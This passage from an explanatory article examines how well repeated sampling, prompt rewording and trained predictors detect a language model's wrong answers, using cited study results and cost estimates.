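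If a question has two possible answers and a model gets it wrong 60 percent of the time, five answers will all agree only about 9 percent of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), so the check raises a warning in the other 91 percent of cases. If the model is wrong every time, its answers always agree, however many are sampled, and the check never raises a warning.

Agreement shows how close f is to 0 or 1, but not which one it is closer to. A question with a failure rate of 0.1 produces as much disagreement as one with a failure rate of 0.9.

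The check's usefulness therefore depends on the model's typical errors. The table uses the general-knowledge results of Pinhanez and colleagues at temperature 0.7. Agreement means that at least nine of ten answers match, and "right" means that the most common answer is correct. Percentages are of all questions.

| Model | Agree, right | Disagree, right | Disagree, wrong | Agree, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
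| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 36% | 39% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 2% | 2% | 17% |

Disagreement flags about 95 percent of the wrong answers from the small model, which few people would now choose to rely on, but it also flags more than half of that model's right answers. It flags only about 10 percent of the larger model's wrong answers.

The leading models in 2026 are far more accurate than either of these, but the same reasoning applies to them. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the questions on Humanity's First Exam again at its highest effort would reveal hardly any of its errors.

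A predictor trained on graded answers can learn which kinds of confident answers are usually wrong. Xiao and colleagues' trained predictor had a discrimination of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama3-70B's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct.

### Asking again or asking differently

Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it would miss. Answers to a repeated question vary only because of sampling and the server, while answers to a reworded question can also vary because of the wording.

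In the NVIDIA study, changing the prompt exposed much more disagreement than repeating it did for Qwen-2 7B, but only slightly more for Llama-3.1 70B.

Results from Faghih and colleagues suggest that rewording may predict failures well in mathematics, where there are many ways to be wrong. On MATH-500, two randomly chosen wordings led GPT-4.1 to different final answers about 5 percent of the time, and Llama-3-8B, which was wrong far more often, about 45 percent of the time. However, this comparison between models doesn't show how well disagreement identifies either model's wrong answers.

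A warning signal doesn't need to separate variation due to wording from variation due to sampling, so five answers to five different wordings are usually more useful than five answers to the same wording. The exception is a company that will always send exactly the same prompt, because rewording would warn it about failures that its users will never see. Faulty paraphrases can also cause false alarms.

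Collecting k answers takes k − 1 extra calls to the model. Rewording also requires someone or something to write the paraphrases and check their meaning, and semantic entropy requires comparing the answers with each other, up to 45 pairs for ten answers. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that a user can sometimes stop early. If the test is whether at least nine out of ten answers match, three answers that all differ are enough to rule that out, but confirming it takes at least nine calls.

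The check therefore uses the most calls on questions where the model is stable. For Llama-3.3-70B in the table above, it would take roughly 800 extra calls per 100 questions to flag about four questions, two of which have a wrong majority answer, or about 400 extra calls for each error caught.

One call to a different model may be a better use of the money. In the earlier example of two models with correlated failures, the second is right on 57 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, which could include some that the first gets wrong every time. The second model is probably right on a smaller share of these persistent errors, because they are likely to be hard for other models too. When the two models disagree, the user still has to find out which is right.
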